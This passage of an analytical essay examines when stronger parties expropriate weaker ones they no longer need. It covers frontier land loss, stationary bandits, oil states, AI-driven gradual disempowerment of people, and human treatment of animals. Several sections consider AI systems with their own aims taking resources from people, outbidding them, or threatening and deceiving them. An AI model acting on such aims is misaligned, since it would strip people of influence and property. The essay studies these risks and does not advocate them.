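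Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, which they date from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted to take Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to buy it instead. Suppose some land is worth 100 to them, its owners would sell for 40, and a war would cost 70. Buying leaves the settlers with 60 and fighting leaves them with 30. If the federal government pays 60 of the cost of the war, fighting leaves them with 90. The war still costs 70 and leaves the country as a whole worse off than a purchase would, but the settlers now prefer it. Settlers became effective lobbyists in Washington as a result. The army had its own reasons to agree, since the "Indian problem" justified keeping a large force and officers won promotion in battle.

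None of this depends on labour. Settlers had little need of Native workers either in 1800, when the government was signing treaties, or in 1870, when it was fighting. By 1870, however, using force had become less of a burden to those who stood to gain from it. The case therefore supports the second premise, that the stronger party often behaves badly where it does not need the weaker one. It also shows that something other than dependence can restrain the stronger party, as the burden of using force did for about fifty years. When that restraint weakened, Native nations had little else to bargain with.

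A high ratio of treaties to battles may mean that settlers bargained in good faith, or only that their threats were believable. Carlos and colleagues describe transactions ranging from free exchange to outright theft. A nation that signed a treaty because it expected to lose a war was expropriated, in the sense used here, without a battle. The treaty counts also include the treaties of the 1830s by which the government removed whole nations west of the Mississippi.

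Congress also ended treaty-making in 1871, so the number of treaties after that was zero regardless of what happened on the frontier. The government continued to obtain land through agreements under other names and through presidential orders.

The number of battles is also an imperfect measure. In *Military-Indian Conflict*, the historian Robert Wooster puts the army's battles and skirmishes with Native Americans at more than 1,500 by the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing, about three per engagement. He adds that volunteers and state units fought an untold number of others. If militia raids were less likely to be recorded than army engagements, the count will make the early decades look more peaceful than they were.

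The timing of the fighting matches the size of the standing army only loosely. The army shrank for a decade after 1867 while fighting continued, so its size alone cannot explain the amount of fighting. The frontier had also moved, and by the middle of the century the government was dealing with mounted nations on the Plains, who were harder to defeat and perhaps harder to reach a settlement with than the farming peoples of the East. Comparing decades therefore also means comparing regions. These difficulties weaken the evidence from timing more than they weaken the argument about who pays for a war.

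### Traders, settlers and mine owners

Fur traders, by contrast, depended on many of the same peoples for their goods. A beaver pelt, like the wild rubber of west central Africa, was worth nothing to a trader until somebody who knew the country had collected it. In 1691 Henry Kelsey, a young employee of the Hudson's Bay Company, travelled onto the plains west of Lake Winnipeg with Assiniboine and Cree companions, hoping to extend the company's trade to a more distant people, who were his companions' enemies. The ethnologist John Ewers mentions that Kelsey had difficulty persuading his companions to cooperate. He needed willing partners, and they could refuse him. Unlike farmers, who wanted the hunters gone, traders also had some interest in their suppliers keeping their hunting grounds.

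The contrast is suggestive, but need was not the only difference. A trader far from help could not have used much force even if he had wanted to, so his good behaviour may have owed as much to weakness as to dependence. The trade also did harm. According to a textbook from the Montana Historical Society, it had already changed economic life in the region, and disease had weakened many tribes, before settlers arrived. The near-destruction of the bison then took away the food that had sustained the Plains peoples for thousands of years, and with it their main alternative to accepting whatever terms the government offered.

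A colony that relies on native labour needs native people to stay, but they are an obstacle to a colony that wants their land. The historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known account of the second kind of colony. His *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) describes a "logic of elimination", in which settlers dissolve native societies and build a new society on the land they have seized. Wolfe distinguishes this from genocide because he thinks settler colonialism always tends towards elimination but does not always involve mass killing. Settlers can also get land by driving people off it or by breaking up the societies that hold it.

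Few colonies fit one type perfectly. In later work, Wolfe (2013) observes that newly arrived colonists generally try to persuade native people to work for them, and he treats Andean mining and the Australian cattle industry, which used Aboriginal workers, as special cases. The same colonists could want labour at first and land afterwards. The distinction is most useful when there is evidence of what colonists wanted other than how they behaved. Without such evidence, researchers can easily label a colony by its treatment of native people and then use the label to explain that treatment.

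In Spanish America, the colonists' need for labour gave little protection to people who could not refuse to work. The Spanish got workers for mines and estates through the *encomienda*, which entitled a colonist to labour or tribute from the people of a district, and the *mita*, a labour draft. The ASEAN Post's *The slavery incentive* argues that laws against slavery did little because slavery was so profitable. Colonists got round the laws with debts that workers could never repay and with "just wars" whose captives they could legally enslave.

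The need for labour did not reliably keep people alive either. In the Caribbean, the native population collapsed early in the colonial period, and Europeans brought in slaves to replace it. Planters needed workers, but the slave trade let them replace any particular group.

The Spanish evidence also complicates Domar's hypothesis that scarce labour encourages coercion by making each worker more worth capturing. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions where the population was dense. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a possible reason. If colonists must pay for guards and officials before they know how many workers they will control, the expense is easier to justify where it can be spread over many workers.

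### Disease, numbers and belief

Disease is the main rival to incentive-based explanations of Native American dispossession. Epidemics killed potential defenders and disrupted the societies that might have organised resistance, which would have made force easier to use regardless of what settlers needed. The size of this effect is uncertain. Twentieth-century estimates of the population north of urban Mexico at the time of contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, though newer archaeological work has lowered the upper figure to 6.1 million. Carlos and colleagues cite recent scholarship that finds earlier writers overestimated the effect of European diseases. Disease also does not easily explain why the government relied on treaties in the East, where epidemics had been occurring for two centuries, and later on war in the West.

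The number of settlers probably mattered a great deal. Using data on land transfers by decade, Carlos and colleagues find that Native nations lost land faster where more settlers lived in adjacent counties. More settlers meant more demand for land, more squatters who occupied it before any agreement, and more voters who wanted the government to take their side. Immigration and railways added to the pressure. Causation may partly run the other way, because people also moved to places where they expected land to become available. Settlement and the cost of force can both be part of the explanation, since a growing population raised the value of taking land and made it easier to take.

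Conflicts among Native nations mattered too. White (1978), in *The Expansion of the Western Sioux*, argues that for most peoples of the northern and central Plains, the crucial invasion of the period was not necessarily the white one. Some nations had stronger reasons to fear their neighbours than to fear the United States. A model with two sides, settlers and "Indians", leaves out these conflicts and the opportunity they gave a government that could deal with nations one at a time.

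Beliefs about race and civilisation are harder to separate from interest. Constant contempt for Native people could not by itself explain a change from treaties to war, but it could explain why so few settlers objected when the change became profitable. It could also have shaped whose agreements they thought binding. Carlos and colleagues suggest that, under good institutions, a side whose strength changes after it signs a contract should not be forced to renegotiate. Native nations had no such security, because the United States, their treaty partner, also controlled the courts, Congress and the army. Over the nineteenth century it used all three to weaken rights it had earlier recognised.

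During the same period, the United States was building unusually strong protections for settlers' property. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that no other country had a keener love of property. The people who took the land therefore widely respected property, but they did not extend that respect to the people whose land they took, who had no vote to defend their claims.

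## Rulers who need taxpayers, workers and soldiers

Native nations had no vote in the government that took their land. Until about two centuries ago very few people anywhere could vote, but most rulers still left their subjects something to live on. One explanation is that a ruler who lives on taxes needs people to keep working, and may also need them to fight for him. If so, a ruler with another source of income should treat people worse, which we can check against the history of oil-rich countries. The expropriators here are mostly human: warlords and dictators, and later the governments and companies that command AI.

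### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China. They conquered territory, taxed it heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, had a reputation for using his army against bandits, and he defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) was struck that most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, although he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left.

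Olson argues that roving bandits take whatever they find, and people who expect this produce little. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out can collect every year, so he gains by taking a regular share and letting people keep the rest.

Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and they work less as the tax rate t rises, so that output is 100(1 − t). The ruler's revenue is then 100t(1 − t).

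| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Revenue peaks at 25 when t is one half. A ruler who cares only about revenue leaves people half of what they produce, because a higher tax rate would bring in less. He still expropriates the other half, and his taxes have halved the country's output.

The same ruler has a selfish reason to prevent murder, because it leaves him with fewer taxpayers, and to pay for some public works. If a road costs 10 and raises output by 30, he builds it because he collects half the increase, or 15. If it raises output by only 15, he would collect 7.5, so he doesn't build it, although the country as a whole would gain.

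All this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. Suppose the ruler in the table seizes the whole harvest of 50, and nobody ever plants for him again. He gains an extra 25 this year and loses 25 in each later year of his rule. If he doesn't discount the future, he can expect to gain overall whenever his chance of staying in power from one year to the next is less than one half. Olson thought that uncertainty about who would succeed a dictator was one reason dictatorships rarely did well economically for more than a generation.

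Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson assumes rulers are close to profit-maximisers, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson recognised that dictators also want armies, prestige and more territory, but these cost money, so a ruler who wants them still has a reason to keep people productive. Yet famines under both Stalin and Mao killed millions of people whose work fed the state. A ruler who needs taxpayers profits from restraint, but some rulers have put other aims first or badly misjudged the effects of their policies.

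Olson compares the settled ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf hunting elk. But a rancher looks after cattle only while they earn him more than other uses of the land would.

Olson expected even a selfish majority to tax less than a dictator would, because its members also earn incomes that high taxes would reduce. In the example, a majority that earned 30% of all market income and shared the tax revenue among its members would choose a tax rate of about 29%, while a majority that earned nothing would choose 50%, the same rate as the dictator. If automation left most people without earnings, they would have reason to vote for heavy taxes on whoever owned the machines, and the owners would have more reason to stop them voting.

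### Giving the ruler an oil field

Suppose the ruler also receives 400 a year from oil. His revenue is then 400 + 100t(1 − t), which still peaks when t is one half, at 425. If he tried to take everything, he would have only the 400 from oil, so he still gains by leaving people half of their output, and he still builds the profitable road.

Without oil, the ruler would lose his whole income if people generally refused to work or pay taxes. Oil would reduce that loss to about 6% of his income, and he could go on paying his guards.

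A ruler with oil income also has more to lose if he is overthrown. Suppose schools would double output, and so raise his tax revenue from 25 to 50 a year, but an educated public would have a one-in-ten chance of removing him and leaving him with nothing. Without oil, schools raise his expected income from 25 to 45, so he builds them. With 400 a year from oil, they lower it from 425 to 405, so he doesn't. In this example, he won't build schools if oil brings in more than 200 a year.

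The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, reason similarly about real oil states. They argue that these governments get less economic return from welfare spending than others would, and that their rulers dislike the political changes that tend to come with a modern, educated population.

Automation could go further than oil does in this example. Oil adds to the ruler's income but doesn't change what the farmers produce. Machines that farmed better than people would make the farmers' work worthless to him, and he might then want their fields as well.

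### Did being needed win people the vote?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Building on his work, Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They add that even collecting taxes depends mostly on people complying without constant coercion.

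Strikes are the clearest evidence that rulers' dependence on workers could win those workers political rights, because strikers can do damage just by withholding their work. In 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament granted it to all adult men, though it gave extra votes to some richer and better-educated men. If machines could have run the mines and mills without workers, the strike would have cost the owners little.

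The evidence from armies is more mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by MacInnes and colleagues on the move from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot-riding warriors, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. At the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men, including many soldiers who had not had it before, but not to women under 30, many of whom had worked in munitions factories. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without offering its soldiers a real choice of government.

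The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give more weight to the threat of revolution. Revolution is one of the risks of using force, and the threat of it could restrain rulers even if nobody needed the rebels' labour. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why frightened elites gave people the vote when they could have offered money and kept control. They answer that the poor can usually threaten a revolution only at certain moments, and the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

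Suppose crises happen about once every ten years, and the poor will call off a revolt only for concessions worth 40. The rich can afford to pay 10 a year. If they pay only during crises, the poor get 10 now and an average of 1 a year afterwards, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 10%. If the poor can vote, they can collect the 10 every year, which is worth 110. The vote solves the commitment problem because it gives the poor power that lasts after the crisis. A ruling group that could put down any revolt would not need to offer the vote.

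None of these explanations covers every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without fearing that they would revolt or needing them as soldiers. India adopted universal suffrage soon after independence, when most of its people were poor farmers and few had much industrial bargaining power. Ideas about equality also mattered, and Drago and Laine accept that the Enlightenment played a part. Being needed probably helped many people win the vote, but some won it without much leverage, and leverage did not always secure it.

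### What oil does to democracy

A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people's work. If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, rentier states should be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes. Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each country a democracy score from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether this share predicted the country's democracy score five years later, after controlling for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

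Ross found that oil made countries less democratic. In his model, relying on oil as much as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lowers a country's democracy score by 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the idea that rulers share power with people they need, since farming employs more workers than oil or mining and brings the state less income.

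The estimated effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovered enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 within five years if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Ross also examined why oil might make countries less democratic. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. The link with taxes faded when he looked two or three years ahead, so taxation seems to explain only a small part of oil's effect. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but allowing for that reduced the effect by only 6%. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, doubted that taxes had led to democracy in the Middle East at all. Waterbury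 wrote that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but not demands for representative government.

A larger difficulty is that oil exporters differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure. When Ross allowed for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. He also tried a stricter method that compares each country only with itself at other times, which rules out permanent differences between countries as the cause. He reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was then not significant.

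Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their criticism on this problem. They also pointed out that a country's reliance on resources depends on more than geology. For instance, if a bad government drives away every other industry, the country will have little to export except oil, and bad government will appear to result from reliance on oil when it is partly the cause. They collected data from 1800 to 2006, which let them follow the same countries over much longer periods, and found no evidence that resources made countries less democratic.

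In 2014 Andersen and Ross replied that the same data do show a harmful effect, but only after the widespread nationalisation of oil industries in the 1970s. Until governments controlled the income from oil, a ruler could have a lot of oil under his territory and still need taxpayers. The reply fits the theory well, because only income that a ruler controls can free him from depending on his people. But researchers can find this kind of explanation by searching the data after a first result disappoints, and oil prices also rose enormously in the same decade.

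These studies support a reasonable but disputed case that oil income helps dictators stay in power. They provide less evidence on whether a new source of income could bring down an established democracy. That question matters more for AI, since much of the leading AI industry is in the United States. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

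### Norway, Oman and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of such an escape. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns that other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, reliable courts and a press that watched the government closely.

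Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the state no longer needed people. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norway still relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Eibl and Hertog note that each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and that in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

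Neither ruler relied mainly on taxing his people's work, so the need for taxpayers does not easily explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who buys off his people can always return to repression, and that AI could make revolt much harder by improving surveillance and supplying armed drones. Public services in Oman kept expanding for decades, which suggests that such bargains can last, but its sultan did not have AI surveillance or armed drones.

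The Gulf monarchies also depend on migrant workers who have little chance of becoming citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and migrants do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive generous public services, and many have well-paid government jobs. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, migrants' right to stay has traditionally depended on a single employer, though some governments have loosened the rules.

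These governments therefore treat citizens better than migrants, even though they need migrants' work more. They depend on migrants as a group, but employers can replace almost any individual with a recruit from abroad, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. Citizens have ties of family, tribe and religion to the rulers and would be much harder to get rid of.

These countries show that rulers may support people in comfort for generations without needing much of their labour, which is encouraging for anyone who expects machines to take over most jobs. However, these countries have few citizens and large incomes, so supporting those citizens is cheap. The rulers also still rely on them politically, and have never had to decide what to do about a population that could neither provide useful work nor resist.

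### AI as a new kind of oil

In a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested that widespread democracy may depend on economic conditions that began with industrialisation, and that automation could end those conditions by making most people's work worthless. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been widespread for only a small part of that time. Democracy's short history doesn't settle whether it will last, since mass literacy and antibiotics are also recent and few people expect them to disappear. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on whether the need for workers helped cause democracy.

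Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil. They expect a few companies and states to control it because it requires enormous amounts of capital, and they expect it to bring in money without employing many people. A government living on that money would gain little by educating the public. They apply the same reasoning to companies. Technology firms have given scarce engineers free meals and laundry service, and will have no reason to once software can replace the engineers.

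Drago and Laine argue that a state that does not need educated workers has no economic reason to fund schools. They answer the common reply that people will always want human teachers for their children by arguing that parents may want them but can't pay them without an income. As a rough warning sign, they suggest the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies and their customers, since they expect the government to resemble a rentier state more as that share grows. For comparison, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

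The comparison holds best for income. In both cases, a ruler can receive money that doesn't pass through the hands of most of the population, and use it to buy support or pay for repression. The comparison also holds for power within the country. If tax revenue comes from a few AI companies, governments have a strong reason to listen to them. Taxation might then still lead to representation, but for the companies rather than most of the population.

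In some ways AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine cite Saudi Arabia's plans for life after oil, and they see no similar limit on AI. Oil states also need people to run the industry, the army and the civil service, whereas AI and robots might eventually do all of this. Even the most neglectful oil dictator has needed loyal human guards, so we can't learn from rentier states how a ruler would behave if he needed nobody.

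Other differences between AI and oil are more hopeful. Oil exporters sell mainly to foreigners, while a company selling AI services at home still needs customers with money, at least until the owners of AI trade mostly with one another. Oil is in fixed places that a government can guard, but people can copy software, and some companies already let anyone download their models. Control over chips and electricity could still concentrate control of AI, but this depends more on policy than the location of an oil field does.

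AI might also make the economy so productive that supporting everyone would take a tiny share of its output. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would help, but they doubt that greed or competition between states has a natural stopping point. They also worry that a state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind its rivals.

### Losing influence without a plot

Drago and Laine describe powerful people and organisations responding to incentives. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people could be dispossessed without any single person or group taking from them, or anyone wanting to. They argue that people keep the economy and the state working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because neither can function without them. If the economy and the state no longer needed people, those deliberate acts would become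 less effective too.

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and café staff all want to be paid, and she has money to spend because someone pays for her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that income would by default go elsewhere, and producers would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

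Kulveit and colleagues find a similar dependence in government. A government needs taxes, and it cannot badly mistreat the groups its soldiers and police come from. An officer can refuse an order, and human judges and officials use their own judgement in applying the law. AI systems could take over much of this work, and each government would feel pressure to let them because its rivals were doing so.

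The argument can be extended to culture. A harmful ideology has usually needed living believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread and sustain an ideology, it could keep doing harm after ruining its believers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others could move the problem somewhere else. For instance, if a democratic state taxed AI and supported people who had lost their jobs, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also note that companies already use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and would have more wealth to use.

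In the milder of two outcomes, people stay rich but lose much of their influence over the economy and the state. This could happen without any expropriation. In the worse outcome, people cannot afford food, land or energy, even though the economy is larger than ever. The first outcome would lead to the second only if something else happened, such as governments ceasing to protect people or AI systems acquiring property and outbidding them.

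Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection people get from being needed is hard to see, because nobody has known a society without it. Their historical evidence comes partly from rentier states, where researchers disagree about the effect. Pensioners are also a difficulty for the theory. Rich democracies spend a great deal on them but need few of them as workers or soldiers, which suggests that votes and family ties can do much to protect people whose labour isn't needed. A supporter of the theory could reply that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, and that nobody knows whether the spending would continue if no one worked.

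More recent work reaches similar conclusions without removing that uncertainty. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews competing explanations for the rise and survival of democracy and considers how advanced AI would affect each. It concludes that the greatest threats are large-scale automation of labour and the inequality this could bring, with automated armies and cheaper repression contributing. This forecast is based on a literature review, so it can be no more certain than the historical explanations it uses. *The political-economic risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging. It adds that, without suitable measures, AI might bring no surge in growth, and inequality would far exceed anything seen before.

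### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual accounts leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, describe changes that reinforce one another but neglect reactions that would slow them down. In his view, people who lose their jobs or influence will form movements, vote for restrictions and perhaps turn to violence. He argues that some of this has begun, citing hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on the use of AI.

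He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social security than the United States, and China's government has more control over its companies. Some countries might limit automation or share its gains while others did neither. Within a country, people whose jobs and savings depended on AI companies could form a political bloc that defended those companies against everybody else.

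The criticism is partly fair. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but mainly to argue that governments with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. That argument has little bearing on the years before governments have such systems, when their police and soldiers are still people with relatives who may be losing their jobs.

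But resistance can fail, and Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use.

British workers eventually gained higher wages and the vote, but they did so while the economy still needed millions of them. People who resist early may secure laws or a share of ownership while strikes still hurt employers. Once employers and armies no longer need people, those who waited will have to rely on existing protections or whatever damage they can still do.

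## How humans treat other species

Animals lack the votes, savings and ability to riot that people may still have after losing their jobs, and few animals can do people much harm. Their treatment is therefore the largest test of the argument's second premise, that stronger parties often mistreat weaker ones they do not need. The comparison applies mainly to AI systems with aims of their own, and less to a human elite that commands AI.

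### Hume's creatures and Smith's dogs

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to give such creatures "gentle usage", but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only human compassion would protect them. He wrote that this is plainly the position of animals.

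Hume used "justice" to mean mainly respect for property and promises. He thought people observe these rules because they are useful, and that in some circumstances they would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to divide things up. If food ran out in a besieged city, people would take whatever kept them alive. Property is useful between these extremes, where work can produce plenty and people are neither saints nor ruffians. The example of the imaginary creatures adds a further condition, that people must be able to make trouble for one another. Someone who can take what he likes from a group without consequences gains nothing by agreeing to respect its property.

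Hume's creatures might be very useful, since they obey commands and could plough fields or copy letters, but they have no means of refusing. In the trade-or-take model, a master would lose nothing by using force, and forced work would be worth as much as willing work. With the earlier figures, a selfish master would gain 130 by taking and only 60 by trading. The example therefore supports the claim that a party with no means of resisting has no secure rights, however much others need its work, which is a different claim from premise 2. *Hume on Resentment* shows how bleak this is. The creatures understand enough to obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

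Babies are a difficulty for this account, because a newborn can inherit a house but cannot make anybody feel its resentment. Hume could reply that the baby's relatives would resent a theft on its behalf. But courts protect orphans' property too, so people who already have rules of property evidently extend them to some who could never have enforced them. Hume thought justice spreads from families to whole societies and then to foreigners, as people find that dealing with one another benefits both sides.

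Hume also thought people could treat other people as if they were a weaker species. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to see Native Americans this way, and abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. In many countries men had reduced women to something like slavery, though Hume believed that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and win a share of their rights. The explanation is patronising, but a weak group can gain from ties to individual members of a strong one.

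Adam Smith, who was more interested in trade than rights, observed that nobody had ever seen two dogs deliberately exchange bones, or one animal signal to another that it would trade something of its own for something of the other's. Smith thought two greyhounds chasing a hare only seem to cooperate, because each wants the same hare at the same moment. He suspected that bargaining depends on reason and speech. Because dogs cannot bargain, a mastiff gets no benefit from a greyhound's speed, whereas a porter and a philosopher can each buy what the other produces.

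Adam Smith wrote that nobody ever saw dogs exchanging bones, but the editor of the Econlib edition notes that it is unclear why a dog would want to swap one bone for another. Smith also underrated animals, since vampire bats feed hungry companions and keep track of which ones refuse to share. But returning favours within a species is very different from bargaining with humans, and Smith was right that very few animals bargain with humans. He attributed this to their inability to make an offer, whereas Hume attributed their lack of rights to their inability to retaliate. Modern writers on AI still disagree along these lines.

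### Paying ants

People who hope that advanced AI will trade with humans often hear the reply that humans do not trade with ants, usually because ants are thought to have nothing worth buying, and people could take it if they did. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this reasoning is wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, or check for smoke inside walls. People cannot seize this work, because attacking a colony gets them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

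Grace estimates what it would cost to hire an ant colony to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She raises the pay to $5 because foraging ants usually gather more than they eat and might need a better offer to give it up. She supposes that meat ants strip a 1.5-kilogram marsupial in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day. At the American rate she quotes for light cleaning, $35 an hour, $5 would pay a person for less than nine minutes.

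Grace's estimate is deliberately rough. The cafeteria would have to put out forty times as much food as the ants cleared away, which might break health rules. But her argument requires only that the ants' work be worth more than their upkeep in some jobs, and cleaning the inside of a pipe seems a good candidate.

Her explanation is that people and ants cannot communicate, which would not be a problem with AI. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep to an agreement from five minutes ago. Very little communication would be enough for a start. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey for leaving and be killed for staying, both sides would gain.

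Some readers have replied that ants lack judgement more than language. Even an ant that understood English could not clear up after a party without constant instructions, and an AI system might find people just as tiresome to supervise. Grace answers that useful trades need only a small part of what the cleverer side can think. That seems right for simple exchanges, but it is unclear how many of those an AI system would want.

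In her kitchen example, if the ants had lived there first, ordering them to leave or die would be expropriation, even if they were given honey for leaving. People already deceive ants with poison that tastes like food. Being able to communicate makes threats and deception easier as well as bargains, so it removes an obstacle to trade without giving the stronger party a reason to prefer trade.

Grace also accepts that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. She points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might keep niche uses for some time afterwards.

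### Talking to animals and owning them

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that humans own animals instead of trading with them, even though they can communicate with many of them and some even understand payment. Lassie gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears, no matter how many millions her trainer earns from her films. If she had been disobedient, people could have bred a more obedient dog, just as they had already bred wolves into dogs.

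Other readers objected that communication with dogs is still poor. One said he would give his dog treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but he couldn't explain the deal to the dog. Better communication might well produce more such exchanges, but the owner would still decide what to offer, and the dog could not leave to work for another household. The objection therefore doesn't refute Gwern's point, which is about who has the power to set the terms.

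The trade-or-take model also leaves out breeding. In the model, the weaker party's wishes are fixed, so the stronger party has to offer something in return for cooperation or force it. But over many generations humans have changed what dogs want, and a dog that loves to please will work for very little. A stronger party that could reshape people's wishes, whether an AI system or a human elite with persuasive AI, might also get willing work without offering much in return.

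Gwern's example of the Syrian wild ass is less convincing. He suggests that people let it die out because horses had replaced it as a riding animal. But horses spread through the region about four thousand years before hunters killed the last wild herds in the early twentieth century, so it is hard to blame the extinction on the switch to horses.

### Being useful and being able to refuse

Animals differ in how much humans need them and in how far they can withhold what humans need. These two differences sort the main cases fairly well.

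| Animals | Do humans need them? | Can they refuse? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens, pigs and cattle | Yes, for food | Hardly at all | Farmers confine and slaughter them |
| Dogs and cats | Yes, for company and some work | A little | Owners feed them and often love them, but control their lives |
| Wild animals on land that people want to farm | Usually not | No | They lose their habitat or people kill them |
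| Honeyguides | Some honey-hunters do | Yes | Hunters leave them free and often reward them |

Farm animals are the most numerous victims of human power, and they suffer because humans have a use for them. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, and many live in crowded sheds. Farmers need a hen's eggs but not her cooperation, so they do not *depend* on her in the sense defined earlier. Like serfdom, this case is weaker evidence for premise 2 than for the danger of being needed and unable to refuse.

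People can still decide which animals live by how useful they are. Male chicks of laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries have usually killed them within a day or so of hatching, billions of them each year. The females live for a year or two, often in cages, until they lay fewer eggs and the farmer replaces them. They live longer because they are useful, but they don't necessarily live well. Farmers have some reason to treat animals well when doing so raises output. A frightened cow gives less milk, for example, so a farmer profits from handling her calmly, but he will still take away her calf if he can sell the milk.

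Wild animals on land that people want for farming fit premise 2 much better. When a company clears a forest to plant oil palms, the orangutans there lose their food and shelter, although the company wants nothing from them and may wish them no harm. The orangutans are in a similar position to the tenant whose landlord sells the building to a data-centre company. People have been more hostile to animals that seemed to threaten their income. In the late nineteenth century, Tasmania's government paid a bounty for each dead thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep.

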